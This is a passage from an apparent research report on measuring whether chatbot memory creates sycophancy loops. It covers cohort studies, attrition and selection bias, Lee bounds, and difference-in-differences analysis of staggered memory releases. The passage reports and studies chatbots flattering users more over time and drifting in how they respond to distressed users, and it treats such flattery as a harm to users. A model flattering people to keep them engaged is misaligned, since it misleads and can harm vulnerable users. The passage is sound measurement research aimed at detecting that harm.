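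As noted earlier, the population changed about three times as much, and the activity groups differed about ten times as much. Across all users over the same six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Conversations grew longer across the whole population but shorter among middle-activity users.

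To find the source of the population trend, Hicke and Tomlinson grouped users who were active on only one to four days by when they had started. Later starters differed from earlier ones in the same direction as the population trend. In the notation above, this comparison measures β + γ, so it can't by itself separate a change in who was joining from a change in Copilot. But a change in Copilot should also have affected established users, and their behaviour barely changed. The arrival of different people is therefore the better explanation, unless growing experience happened to cancel the effect of the date across the measures.

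The activity groups have a weakness that the researchers do not discuss. Someone who joined on 1 September could be active on at most 30 days before the data ended, so the heaviest users must be mostly early joiners. This probably does not explain the gap between heavy and light users, and may even have narrowed it, because later newcomers behaved more like heavy users. These groups would cause a worse problem in a loop study. If flattery brings people back, the number of days they use the product is partly a result of the loop, so comparing only users with similar totals would hide some of the loop's effect.

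The study did not score Copilot's replies for sycophancy, so flattery may be less stable than these habits. Ruth could ask the same kind of question for six months while the answers became steadily more flattering. The study might not detect even a change in her beliefs, because her questions about sales and the moon would still count as business questions.

Copilot users in all three activity groups used it for 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in their last quarter than in their first. This may matter for memory. When a person settles on a few subjects, the product has more occasions to retrieve an old note about one of them, which would raise the loop gain.

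Stable averages can also hide changes in individual users, as the researchers acknowledge. If flattery rose by 20 percentage points for 2% of users and fell by 20 points for another 2%, the mean would not change.

### A chatbot that asked fewer questions

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the chatbot's side of repeated conversations. Its data on change over time came from an earlier study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which recruited people who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.AI. Participants talked to a plain chatbot running on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. From the second week on, the chatbot received their earlier chats as context. The study began with 110 participants and had 84 in the last week.

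The bot started week one with no stored history, but participants brought habits and expectations from the companions they already used. Hwang and colleagues found that, from the third week, participants' views of the new bot moved closer to their views of those companions.

Chu and colleagues had a language model sort each user message into one of five categories, such as distress with an outside cause or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven. They then estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a system's behaviour which replies it seems to favour. The estimates were generally close to smoothed counts, though.

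When users expressed distress that came from within, such as sadness or guilt, the probability of a follow-up question fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points from week one to week four. For distress with an outside cause, such as a lost job, it fell by 6.5 points a week, or about 19 points over the same period. Replies that set a boundary, challenged the user or referred them elsewhere became more common after internal distress, by 3.7 points a week. Across all conversations, most of the growth in this category came from boundaries and referrals. Only 8% came from the bot challenging the user, although this figure is uncertain because week one contained just 21 replies of this kind.

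A second analysis used simple counts and gave each participant a separate baseline. The fall after external distress was larger than in the main analysis, at 9.3 points a week, and clearly significant. The fall after internal distress, the largest effect in the main analysis, was 5.6 points and no longer significant, so it is less certain than the fall after external distress.

The researchers then asked whether users had simply begun to write different things. They used three checks:

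1. They compared the mix of user messages from week to week and found no detectable shift (p = 0.578).
2. They recalculated the later weeks as if users had kept the week-one mix. Across all conversations, follow-up questions fell by 6.3 points instead of the observed 6.2.
3. They had a different language model label all the GPT-4.1 conversations again. It also found a steady rise in boundaries, pushback and referrals, from 2.9% to 6.0% of replies.

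These checks make it unlikely that a changing mix of messages caused the drift. They are less able to rule out changes within a category, since a user who mentions sadness in week one and describes it at length in week four stays in the same category. The only such change the researchers could measure was small and would, if anything, have hidden part of the decline.

The cause is still unknown. Participants seem to have gone through the four weeks together, so experience, session number and calendar date all increased at the same time, and a change to the hosted model would have looked the same as an effect of the stored chats. Starting a second group two weeks later would have helped to separate the two, and a group whose bot kept no memory of earlier chats would have tested the effect of memory directly. The cause could also be harmless, since a bot with three weeks of someone's history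 in its prompt may have less to ask.

The drift is not clearly sycophantic either. The closest measure, how often the bot agreed with a belief the user had expressed, rose by 2.4 points a week. That increase was far from significant (p = 0.663), but the study was too small to rule out a substantial change. The study does show that a chatbot's replies can shift over a few sessions while the broad content of users' messages stays the same, which a study of users' habits alone would miss.

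### Emotional use among the heaviest users

OpenAI's part of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* followed a cohort of extremely heavy users. Each day, OpenAI added anyone among the top 1,000 users by number of Advanced Voice Mode messages, then tracked them for the rest of the study. After the researchers removed people who chatted mostly in languages other than English, the cohort had about 6,000 users over three months. They compared it with a random sample of voice users.

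Emotional use was very uneven across the 6,000 users. Most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over the whole product would barely reflect these people's use.

Users joined the cohort on a day of exceptional use, which makes the trends harder to interpret. Their use would probably have fallen afterwards anyway, and emotional conversations may have fallen with it. This could explain some of the flat and downward trends described earlier. The researchers also warn that they observed these users only after heavy use had begun. If a loop had helped to make someone a heavy user, most of its growth would have come before the first recorded conversation.

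They also compared heavy users with and without custom instructions, and found no meaningful difference in how often the classifiers fired. This is weak evidence that instructions matter little, because the comparison groups together people who ask for bluntness and people who ask for affection.

Regression to the mean also appeared in the accompanying 28-day trial of 981 people. Participants who began with little social contact tended to report more at the end, and those who began with a lot tended to report less. Someone who looked only at the least sociable participants might have concluded that the chatbot helped them, yet people who used ChatGPT for longer tended to lose social contact. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the fuller report on the trial, average use was 5.32 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four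 weeks, with a long tail of much heavier users. The researchers say 28 days may be too short to see a meaningful change.

Later studies have followed people for longer or controlled what the chatbot did. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Two surveys can show that someone changed, but not whether the change was gradual or followed a single bad month. They also don't record what the chatbot said in between.

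*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship. This is a much stronger test of how sycophancy affects people, but it covers only half of a loop because the researchers fixed how each chatbot behaved. A user who came to expect praise could not make the chatbot more sycophantic in the next session.

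### A cohort that could find a rare loop

None of these cohorts combines new users, scores for the chatbot's behaviour and enough people to find something rare. If one user in 10,000 were in a harmful loop, a random sample the size of Hicke and Tomlinson's would have a 30% chance of containing no such user.

A better cohort study would enroll new accounts in weekly batches over about three months, so that on any date the accounts had different amounts of experience. It would follow each account for six months from its first session and store the date, session number, model version and memory text in the prompt along with the scores. The results should cover the same length of time for every account, because otherwise the early batches would supply all the evidence about long experience.

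The mean change across users is the right measure for detecting a mild loop that affects many people. Suppose 50,000 ordinary users have ten sessions each and the chatbot flatters them in about 10% of sessions. Ignoring any effect of the date, comparing their first five sessions with their last five would measure the mean change to within about 0.17 percentage points. But if one user in 10,000 goes from 10% to 40%, the mean rises by only 0.003 points, so finding these users requires looking at each user's change.

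A simple rule for users with at least 60 sessions is to compare each user's first 30 sessions with the next 30, and flag anyone with at least six more affected sessions in the second set. This would wrongly flag about 1% of users whose share of affected sessions stays at 10%, and catch about 87% of those whose share rises from 10% to 40%. With half as many sessions per user, a rule with a similar false alarm rate would miss at least a third of the users with that rise.

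Only heavy users have that many sessions, so the cohort should include far more of them than a random sample would. Suppose 5% of new users become heavy users and account for 80% of all loops. One heavy user in 625 would then be in a loop. The table compares two cohorts of 100,000 people.

| | Random sample | Half heavy users, half others |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Heavy users in a loop | 8 | 80 |
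| Flagged because of a loop | 7 | 70 |
| Flagged by chance | 50 | 500 |
| Typical chance variation in flags | ±7 | ±22 |

In the random sample, the seven extra flags are within the usual variation. In the other cohort, the 70 extra flags are about three times the usual variation, which is good evidence of a real effect, even though most flagged users are still false alarms. To estimate how many flags to expect by chance, the provider can subtract each week's average score, shuffle each user's sessions and apply the rule again.

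The provider should identify heavy users by their activity in the first two weeks, rather than their total over the study, and measure the trend from later sessions. To estimate how common loops are among all users, it would give each heavy user a weight of 0.1 and each other user a weight of 1.9. Oversampling heavy users helps less with this estimate than with finding cases, because the few loops among other users would be weighted so heavily. The estimate's typical error would fall from about 32% of the true rate to about 21%.

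Shuffling does not account for a divorce or an illness that raises the rate for a few weeks. To check for this, the provider can compare the flagged users with those whose rate fell by the same amount. Temporary crises should come early about as often as late, so they should produce roughly as many falls as rises, whereas a loop that starts from an empty memory should mainly produce rises. The comparison matters because OpenAI found that small groups of heavy users moved in both directions. But the number of falls also varies by chance, so the 70 extra rises would be only about twice the typical variation in the difference. Restoring the original margin would take about 100,000 heavy users, whom the provider would have to find among some two million new accounts.

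## Correcting for who returns and who leaves

Every week some members of a cohort stop using the chatbot, which is called attrition. If staying is related to the behaviour under study, a trend measured only among the users who stayed will have survivorship bias.

Suppose a cohort has 1,000 users. Each user's score is the share of the chatbot's messages to them that contain flattery, and it never changes. For 500 users, the score is 0.10 and the probability of returning the next week is 0.5. For the other 500, the score is 0.30 and the probability is 0.9. Anyone who misses a week never comes back. The expected numbers are as follows.

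| Week | Users scoring 0.10 | Users scoring 0.30 | Mean score of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 250 | 450 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 125 | 405 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 63 | 365 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 31 | 328 | 0.28 |

The mean rises by about two-fifths in four weeks only because the low scorers leave faster, though a loop might produce a similar rise.

The same thing happens in real data. Barbosa and colleagues found that the average number of posts per active Reddit user rises with time since the first post because less active people leave early, not because people post more the longer they stay. Those who stayed longest had been more active from the start. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes a similar error within single visits to a social media feed. People spent less and less time on each item as a visit went on, but the pooled data were misleading because the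 fastest readers also had the shortest visits, so the later averages came from slower readers.

Attrition can also hide a loop. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are in a loop that raises their score by 0.10 a week, from 0.10 to 0.50 in week 4, while the other 900 stay at 0.10. If no one left, the mean would reach 0.14. But suppose that each week half of the users in the loop leave, perhaps because they feel unwell or a relative steps in, and a tenth of the others leave too. Only about six of the 100 then remain in week 4, and the mean is 0.104. It never exceeds 0.107 in the earlier weeks.

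The same product probably has some users who return for praise and others who leave after the chatbot has harmed them. These two groups can offset each other in an average, so a flat average is weak evidence that there is no loop.

### Four filters between users and the data

Leaving is one of four filters that decide which sessions an analyst sees. Each can bias the result in either direction.

| Filter | Can exaggerate a loop when | Can hide a loop when |
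|---|---|---|
| Who enters the logs | The product begins to attract or record people who are prone to the behaviour | People arrive with beliefs that another chatbot has already strengthened |
| Who logs in or consents | People volunteer because a chatbot harmed them | People with intense or embarrassing chats stay logged out or refuse |
| Who comes back | People return for the flattery | Harmed users leave or move to another product |
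| Whose chats survive deletion | People delete embarrassing chats but haven't yet deleted the latest ones | People delete their worst chats or close the account after a crisis |

A change in what a company records can look like a change in its users. OpenAI's data include messages from logged-out users only from March 2025 onward, so Chatterji and colleagues excluded these users for the whole period. This avoids a false jump in March, but it means the results don't cover logged-out users.

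Chatterji and colleagues' sample also covers only consumer plans, so people whose employers give them business accounts may move their work chats out of it. Work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total in the year to June 2025, and the researchers attribute most of the fall to changes within cohorts rather than to new kinds of user. But a cohort's average can also change because some members leave or move part of their use elsewhere, so a trend within a cohort does not establish that individual members changed how they use the chatbot.

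Filters can also act one after another. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) matched answers from a survey launched in April with the respondents' sessions from mid-May to early June. It warns that people who completed the survey may differ from those who did not. To reduce noise, it also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people. Someone who answered in April and stopped using Claude in early May would have passed the consent filter but failed the return filter. This matters little in a study of active users' attitudes to work, but in a study of loops that person could be the case of most interest.

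Deletion can create a false trend because users have had more time to delete old chats. Suppose the chatbot flatters a group of users in 10% of their sessions, and they eventually delete half of the flattering sessions out of embarrassment. Flattery then appears in 5 of every 95 surviving old sessions, or about 5%. It still appears in 10% of last week's sessions, which nobody has deleted yet, so the behaviour seems to have doubled.

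Chatterji and colleagues excluded deactivated and banned accounts, and Barbosa and colleagues removed posts by deleted users. If researchers apply such a filter when they extract the data, a person who closes an account in June also disappears from the January data. The cohort is then missing some of the people who later left, even in its first week, so its attrition looks lower than it was. To avoid this, a provider has to record who is in the cohort on the day they join and keep at least a count of those who close their accounts.

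### Why requiring a later return selects on the outcome

Many studies include only users with a minimum number of sessions. Zhu and colleagues required ten for their core group, and Hicke and Tomlinson dropped Copilot users with fewer than four active days from their analysis of individual trends. A minimum is understandable because nobody can measure a trend from one session. But if the chatbot's behaviour affects whether people come back, the minimum selects users partly by how the chatbot behaved with them.

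Suppose the chatbot flatters 200 of 1,000 new users in their first session, by chance. Of those it flattered, 90% (180 people) return, compared with 50% (400 people) of the rest. In the second session, the chance of flattery is again 20% for everyone. An analyst who keeps only people with two sessions will find flattery in 31% of the first sessions (180 of 580) and 20% of the second. The behaviour seems to fall by 11 percentage points, although it has not changed. If a real loop had raised the second rate to 31%, the analyst would have found no change.

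Comparing each person's sessions with one another does not solve this, because the first session partly determined which 580 people are in the data. Grouping people by how long they eventually stayed has the same weakness. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* recommends this grouping for the social media feed, and it works when the length of a visit reflects a stable difference between readers. But a loop may itself change how many sessions a person has. The grouping can still show that stayers and leavers differed from the start, as on Reddit, but it cannot measure how much the loop changed anyone.

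### What "Learning curves" found about long-standing Claude users

*Learning curves*, the March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), shows how difficult this problem is even for a company with excellent data. It compares one week of February conversations from users who had signed up at least six months earlier with those from everyone else. Claude judged the long-standing users' conversations successful about five percentage points more often. The summary gives the difference as 10%, presumably a relative figure.

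Long-standing users also brought different tasks. They were seven percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and their prompts tended to require more education to understand. If Claude is better at such tasks, the difference in tasks alone could explain these users' success. The researchers compared the two groups within the same narrow kind of request, such as financial analysis of specific companies, and the gap in success fell to about three points. When they also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country, the gap was about four points.

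These controls make it unlikely that task choice explains the whole gap, but they do not correct for who leaves. Within any task, people who got poor answers may have been the first to quit. Anthropic acknowledges an "inherent survivorship bias", since the data contain nobody who signed up a year earlier and then stopped using Claude. It also notes that early adopters may simply have been more technical.

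Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%, for an average of 70%. If 30% of the first group and 70% of the second are still using Claude six months later, and both use it equally often, the average among those who remain is 74%, four points higher even though nobody has learned anything. This example assumes strong selection, but people can leave a chatbot at any time, and unsuccessful users have an obvious reason to.

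The newcomers in the sample were also unusual, because the week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. The results were similar however the researchers defined a long-standing user, so the choice of six months probably made little difference. But under any such definition, they were still comparing people who had already stayed with a group that included many who would soon leave.

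Anthropic suggests, as one possible explanation among several, that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. Some learning seems likely, but in the Copilot cohort task completion rose by at most 2% within users, which is some reason to think that selection accounts for much of the gap. Anthropic could test this by taking everyone who signed up in a given month and comparing the first-week success of those who stayed with that of those who left. If those who stayed did better from the start, departures explain at least part of the gap.

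A loop study that copied this design would have the same problem. If long-standing users received more flattery than newcomers within the same task, the cause could be a loop, but it could also be that people who dislike flattery had left.

### Corrections that use the recorded data

The simplest safeguard is to fix the cohort at the start and report departures alongside the results. In the first example, the report would show that 641 of the 1,000 users had left by week 4, and that in week 0 those users had averaged 0.15 while the users who stayed had averaged 0.28. Readers could then see that the rise came from departures. This method needs no assumption about why people leave, but it doesn't estimate what they would have experienced had they stayed.

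A provider can fill part of that gap by contacting a random sample of the people who left. Some will have moved to another chatbot, and researchers could score their chats there with their permission. Others will have stopped using chatbots, so they will have no later chats to score.

The provider can also count affected sessions per original member, counting zero for those who left. This measures how much flattery the cohort received in total, which may be what matters most for harm. But the count depends on both how often people return and how often sessions are affected, so a memory feature that brings more people back will raise it even if the sessions themselves don't change.

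Comparing users with themselves removes the false trend in the first example, since everyone's change is zero. It works even if the analyst doesn't know why people leave, as long as the reason is a fixed trait. It fails when the reason changes along with the behaviour. Suppose relatives persuade some users to stop when the chats become alarming. The provider has no record of the relatives' involvement, and the affected timelines end just as the score is climbing fastest, so the average change among the remaining users understates the change across all users.

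Inverse-probability weighting makes the remaining users stand in for similar users who left. Each counts in proportion to

1 / (probability of still being present).

In the first example, a low scorer has a probability of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 of being present in week 4 and gets a weight of 16. A high scorer has a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and gets a weight of 1.52. With these weights, the 31 low scorers count as 500 people and so do the 328 high scorers, which returns the mean to 0.20. In the two-session example, weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.5 bring the first-session rate back from 31% to 20%.

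The analyst has to estimate these probabilities from recorded facts such as earlier scores, how often the person chats and on what subjects. Every kind of user must have some chance of staying, because weighting can't represent a group that has left entirely. Large weights also make the result unstable, since a few odd sessions among the 31 low scorers would each count 16 times.

Weighting works only if, among users with the same records, those who left would have had the same later scores as those who stayed. If the analyst in the first example had no information that separated the two groups, every remaining user would get the same weight of about 2.8 and the mean would stay at 0.28. Weighting also cannot correct for the relatives' unrecorded talks. It gives more weight to users with similar records whose relatives did not step in, perhaps because their chats were less alarming.

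### Modelling behaviour and departure together

A joint model allows for unrecorded reasons by estimating the behaviour and the decision to return at the same time. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, sets out a standard version, which he traces to Heckman, for wages that researchers can observe only when people have a job. Applied to chatbots, and leaving out users' recorded characteristics, it is

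Y* = βD + U

Z* = γD + V.

Here D is 1 if memory is on and 0 if it is off, Y* is the flattery score a user would have in a later week, and Z* is the user's inclination to return. The analyst sees the score only if Z* is at least zero. β is the effect of memory on the score, and γ is its effect on the inclination to return. U and V stand for everything else that affects the score and the inclination to return, respectively. If people who are easily flattered also come back more, U and V are correlated, and comparing the scores of those who returned gives a wrong estimate of β. The model estimates the correlation and corrects for it.

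Doing this credibly usually requires something that affects whether people return but has no direct effect on the behaviour. Lee's data covered many personal characteristics, including education, earlier jobs and criminal records, but he rejected this approach because each one that predicted employment could plausibly affect wages too.

A chatbot company could create a suitable factor by sending reminders to a random group of users. A reminder should bring some people back without making the chatbot more flattering. But it would invite people back into possible loops, which is hard to justify if the researchers suspect serious harm. The results would also be most informative about users who can be persuaded by a reminder, and someone who left after a crisis may not be one of them. Researchers would then have to extrapolate to that person using the model's assumptions about the shape of U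 and V, which they can't fully check against the data.

### Lee's bounds

Lee's own method calculates a range rather than a single answer. It requires that receiving the treatment, here memory, be unrelated to everything else that affects people's scores and whether they return. Random assignment is one way to ensure this. Lee applied the method to a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. The programme may have raised wages but also changed who had a job.

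Suppose a provider randomly gives memory to half of its new users, and 80% of them are still present a month later, compared with 60% of those without memory. Assume that memory never drives anyone away. The 60% who return without memory would then also have returned with it, and the memory group contains an extra 20% who came back only because of memory. Their share of the returning memory group is

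(0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25.

Nobody can tell which users make up this quarter, so the analyst considers the two extreme cases. If each group has 1,000 people, 800 of the memory group return. Sorted by flattery score, those 800 might look like this.

| Returning memory users | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 200 | 0.05 |
| Second quarter | 200 | 0.10 |
| Third quarter | 200 | 0.20 |
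| Highest quarter | 200 | 0.45 |

If returning users average 0.20 in the memory group and the 600 who return without memory average 0.15, the simple difference is 0.05. Removing the highest quarter of the memory group lowers its mean to 0.117, for an effect of −0.03. Removing the lowest quarter raises it to 0.25, for an effect of +0.10. The true effect on people who would return either way lies between these limits, so this experiment couldn't establish whether memory makes flattery better or worse.

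The bounds hold even if people leave for unrecorded reasons, provided memory affects returning in only one direction. Lee calls this assumption fundamentally untestable, and it is doubtful for chatbots because memory may bring back people who enjoy being known and drive away people like Del Rosario, whose chatbot kept mentioning his divorce.

Lee describes an alternative by Zhang and Rubin that drops the assumption. It works here because the two return rates add up to more than 100%. Only 20% of the memory group left, so at most 20% of users would return only if they had no memory. Similarly, at most 40% would return only if they had it. The analyst therefore trims a third of those who returned without memory and half of those who returned with it. An older method by Horowitz and Manski replaces every missing score with the lowest or highest possible value, here 0 or 1.

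The table compares the results, assuming that the lowest, middle and highest thirds of those who returned without memory average 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30.

| Method | Assumption about returning | Whom it covers | Effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | Memory does not change who returns | Users who return | 0.05 |
| Lee | Memory drives nobody away | Users who would return either way | −0.03 to 0.10 |
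| Zhang and Rubin | None | Users who would return either way | −0.13 to 0.25 |
| Horowitz and Manski | None | Everyone | −0.33 to 0.27 |

The width of Lee's range depends mainly on the gap between the two return rates, and much less on how many people are missing in total. In the Job Corps data, wages were missing for about 54% of people 90 weeks after random assignment, yet his bounds on the wage effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. They were so close because almost equal shares of the two groups had jobs. After four years he could still rule out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%, whereas Horowitz and Manski's method gave a range from −75% to 80%. In the chatbot experiment, if 61% of users returned with memory and 60% without, the analyst would trim less than 2% of the returning users with memory.

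Lee's bounds are much less useful for rare behaviours. If 1% of returning memory users are in a harmful loop, trimming a quarter of the group can remove all of them, so the lower bound can never show an increase. The method also leaves out users who came back only because of memory, so it would miss most of the harm if memory does harm mainly by drawing back people who would otherwise have left.

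### Why a study of harmed users cannot give a rate

Some researchers start with the people whom the other filters exclude, as Moore and colleagues did with their 19 chat logs. Such a study cannot give a rate of harm, because it includes only some of the people harmed and does not count how many people used the product. The 19 cases could have come from a thousand users or a hundred million. Recruiting 1,900 more would not help, because the study selects only people who have been harmed.

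Recruiting people by outcome can also affect the apparent trend. If people join a study because their chats ended badly, their last sessions will tend to look worse than their first, even among users whose scores varied at random.

Adding a comparison group of unharmed users would let researchers estimate relative risk. Suppose 15 of 19 harmed users had memory switched on, compared with 60% of similar users who came to no harm. The odds of having memory on are 15 to 4 among harmed users and 60 to 40 among the others, a ratio of 2.5. If harm is rare, the risk with memory on is also about 2.5 times the risk with it off, provided the harmed people who came forward are typical of all harmed users in their use of memory. But this ratio doesn't give the absolute risk, which could be one in a million with memory off and 2.5 in a million with it on, or one in a thousand and 2.5 in a thousand. A company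 would respond very differently in these two cases.

A provider could also test its filters on volunteers who have been harmed. With their consent, it could look up their accounts and count how many would have remained in its usual research sample after the exclusions for deleted chats, closed accounts and refusals. If only six of 19 remained, any rate of harm calculated from that sample would probably be far too low.

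## Using the staggered release of memory features as a natural experiment

A cohort study in which everyone has memory lacks a comparison group, even after researchers correct for departures. Companies sometimes create such a group by accident, because they tend to give a new feature to some users weeks before others. In this kind of staggered rollout, the users still waiting give an idea of what would have happened without the feature. Economists call this a natural experiment.

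### Which users received memory first

OpenAI has released ChatGPT's memory to users in many stages. The table draws on OpenAI's release notes and the dated updates to its original announcement. For 2025, "Europe" means the European Union, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

| Date | Feature | Who received it | Default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Saved memories (test) | A small share of Free and Plus users | Users could turn it off |
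| 29 April 2024 | Saved memories | Plus users outside Europe and Korea | Users could turn it off |
| 5 September 2024 | Saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users | Users could turn it off |
| 10 April 2025 | Reference to all past chats | Plus and Pro users, apparently outside Europe | On, unless the user had already opted out of memory |
| 8 May 2025 | Reference to past chats | Plus and Pro users in Europe | Off |
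| 3 June 2025 | Lighter version, based on recent chats | Free users | On for accounts with memory enabled; off in Europe |
| 15 January 2026 | More reliable recall of details from past chats | Plus and Pro users worldwide | Worked only with reference to past chats on |
| 5 May 2026 | Wider use of past chats, files and Gmail | Plus and Pro users | Users could turn memory off |
| 4 June 2026 | Rebuilt memory system | Plus and Pro users in the US, then other plans and countries over several weeks | On, with the option of returning to saved memories |

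OpenAI's April 2025 announcement does not mention an exception for Europe, but the extension to Europe on 8 May implies there was one. The 8 May note also says that paying users elsewhere "will receive" the upgrade, so some may still have been waiting. Only OpenAI's account records can show who had the feature on a given day.

The same method would work for any release of Claude's or Gemini's memory features that reached some plans or countries first.

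The 2025 release dates allow two comparisons. Paying users outside Europe got the new feature 28 days before paying users in Europe and 54 days before free users. But free users had been able to save memories since September 2024, so a comparison with them measures the effect of having more memory rather than having any at all.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences is the change in a group that received a feature minus the change in a group that did not. The invented figures below give the share of sessions with flattery in the month before and the month after a release.

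| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory released | 4.0% | 5.5% | +1.5 points |
| Memory withheld | 3.8% | 4.3% | +0.5 points |

The estimated effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 percentage point. Looking only at the released group would give 1.5 points, which includes a half-point change that both groups experienced, perhaps because of a new model. Comparing the two groups only after the release would give 1.2 points, which includes the 0.2 by which they already differed.

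The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call this the parallel trends assumption and describe it as fundamentally untestable, because nobody can observe how the group that received memory would have changed without it. The groups may start at different levels, as they do here, but the gap between them must not already be growing. If paying users were already turning to personal subjects faster than free users, the method would wrongly attribute the growing gap to memory. Earlier data provide a partial check, because a gap that stayed steady for several months before the release would probably have stayed steady for another month without it.

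With 10,000 unrelated sessions in each of the four cells, the 95% margin of error on the estimate would be about ±0.8 points, and with 100,000 it would be about ±0.25. The true margin would be wider because one person's sessions resemble each other. Adding users also doesn't correct the bias from events that affect a whole region. If European universities held their exams in the month after the release and American ones did not, a million students would show the same misleading difference as a thousand. Studying several releases in different places and years protects against this better than using one very large sample.

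### How the effect should grow if there is a loop

A single before-and-after estimate cannot distinguish a loop from a fixed side effect of memory. An event study estimates the difference between the groups separately for each week or session, counted from the release. Estimates from before the release should be close to zero. If there is a loop, estimates from after the release should grow as sessions accumulate.

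The table compares three hypothetical ways that memory could raise a flattery rate of 5%. With a fixed effect, memory adds one percentage point from the first session onwards. With a filling memory, every session leaves notes about the user, whether or not the chatbot flattered them, and each session's notes add 0.1 points to the rate in every later session. With a loop, only flattering sessions leave a trace, and each trace adds two points to the rate in every later session.

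| Sessions since release | Fixed effect | Filling memory | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 10 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| 20 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| 40 | +1.0 | +4.0 | +6.0 |

An effect that grows over time is evidence against a fixed effect, but it does not establish a loop. After 20 sessions, the loop's effect is only 0.4 points larger than that of a memory that is simply filling up, and few studies could measure that difference. Reference to past chats is even harder to interpret because it could draw on old conversations from its first day, so its effect might jump before it began to grow.

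Growing effects also cause trouble for two-way fixed effects, the regression that analysts have usually applied to staggered rollouts. It gives each user and each date a separate baseline:

y(i,t) = a(i) + w(t) + β · D(i,t) + e(i,t)

Here a(i) is the user's baseline, w(t) is a change on date t that affects everyone, and D(i,t) is 1 if the user has memory on that date and 0 otherwise. β should measure the effect of memory. In the following example, two groups of equal size receive memory a month apart. Memory adds one point to the flattery rate in a user's first month with it and three points in the second.

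| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from month 2 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Memory from month 3 | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The regression estimates β as exactly zero. It averages two comparisons. Between months 1 and 2, the early group rises by one point and the late group stays level, which gives +1. Between months 2 and 3, the late group rises by one point, but the regression uses the early group as its control, and that group rises by two points because its own effect is still growing. This gives −1. In terms of the three true effects, the estimate is

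β = 1 − ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 0.

The early group's second month has a negative weight, so a stronger loop would push the estimate below zero and make memory appear to reduce flattery. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that the regression works well with only two periods, so the earlier example, which has one period before the release and one after, avoids this problem.

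Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by never using people who already have the feature as controls. For each group g, defined by the date on which it received memory, and each later date t, they calculate

effect(g,t) = change in group g from just before its release to t − change over the same dates in users without memory.

If the example had a third group that never received memory and stayed at 4%, the early group's effect in month 3 would be (7 − 4) − (4 − 4) = 3 points, which is correct. Without that group, nobody can calculate any effect for month 3, because everyone then has memory. Real releases have the same problem once they reach the last plan and country.

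The analyst can then average these effects by length of exposure, which is the right summary for a loop. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that each average covers only the groups observed for that long. The figure for six months after release may therefore come entirely from the users who received the feature first. If those users are also more easily flattered, the average will rise with exposure even if no individual's risk does. Using the same groups for every length of exposure avoids this.

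The choice of method can change the answer, but a better estimator does not fix a bad comparison group. Callaway and Sant'Anna studied the effect of American states' minimum wage rises on teenage employment between 2001 and 2007. A two-way fixed effects regression that allowed for regional differences found no harm to employment, while their own method found a fall. But their check on the earlier years also found evidence against parallel trends, and they advise readers to interpret the result with care.

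### Assigned releases and chosen adoption

A company's release date is useful because users do not choose it. By contrast, the people studied by Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* chose when to adopt. The study applied Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to the browsing records of 2,041 people who began using chatbots at different times from December 2022 onwards, with people who had not yet started as the controls. Web searches declined slowly, and from about 20 weeks after adoption they were more than 20% below their earlier level. The method can therefore detect an effect that builds up over months, as a loop's might.

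However, these people decided for themselves when to start. Someone who begins a new job may take up a chatbot and change their browsing habits in the same week, and the method would attribute the change in browsing to the chatbot. To guard against this, Padilla and colleagues adjusted for each person's use of email, shopping and news sites, which they expected chatbots to leave unchanged. Requests to those sites rose by about 23% of their usual level in the first three weeks and then showed no clear change. They attribute the brief rise to their definition of adoption, which required some chatbot use in three consecutive weeks and so tended to select weeks when people were using their computers anyway.

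That definition would be a bigger problem in a study of loops, because anyone who tried memory, found it unpleasant and switched it off within two weeks would not count as having adopted it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which studied open-source software projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, also depends on adoption dates that the projects presumably chose.

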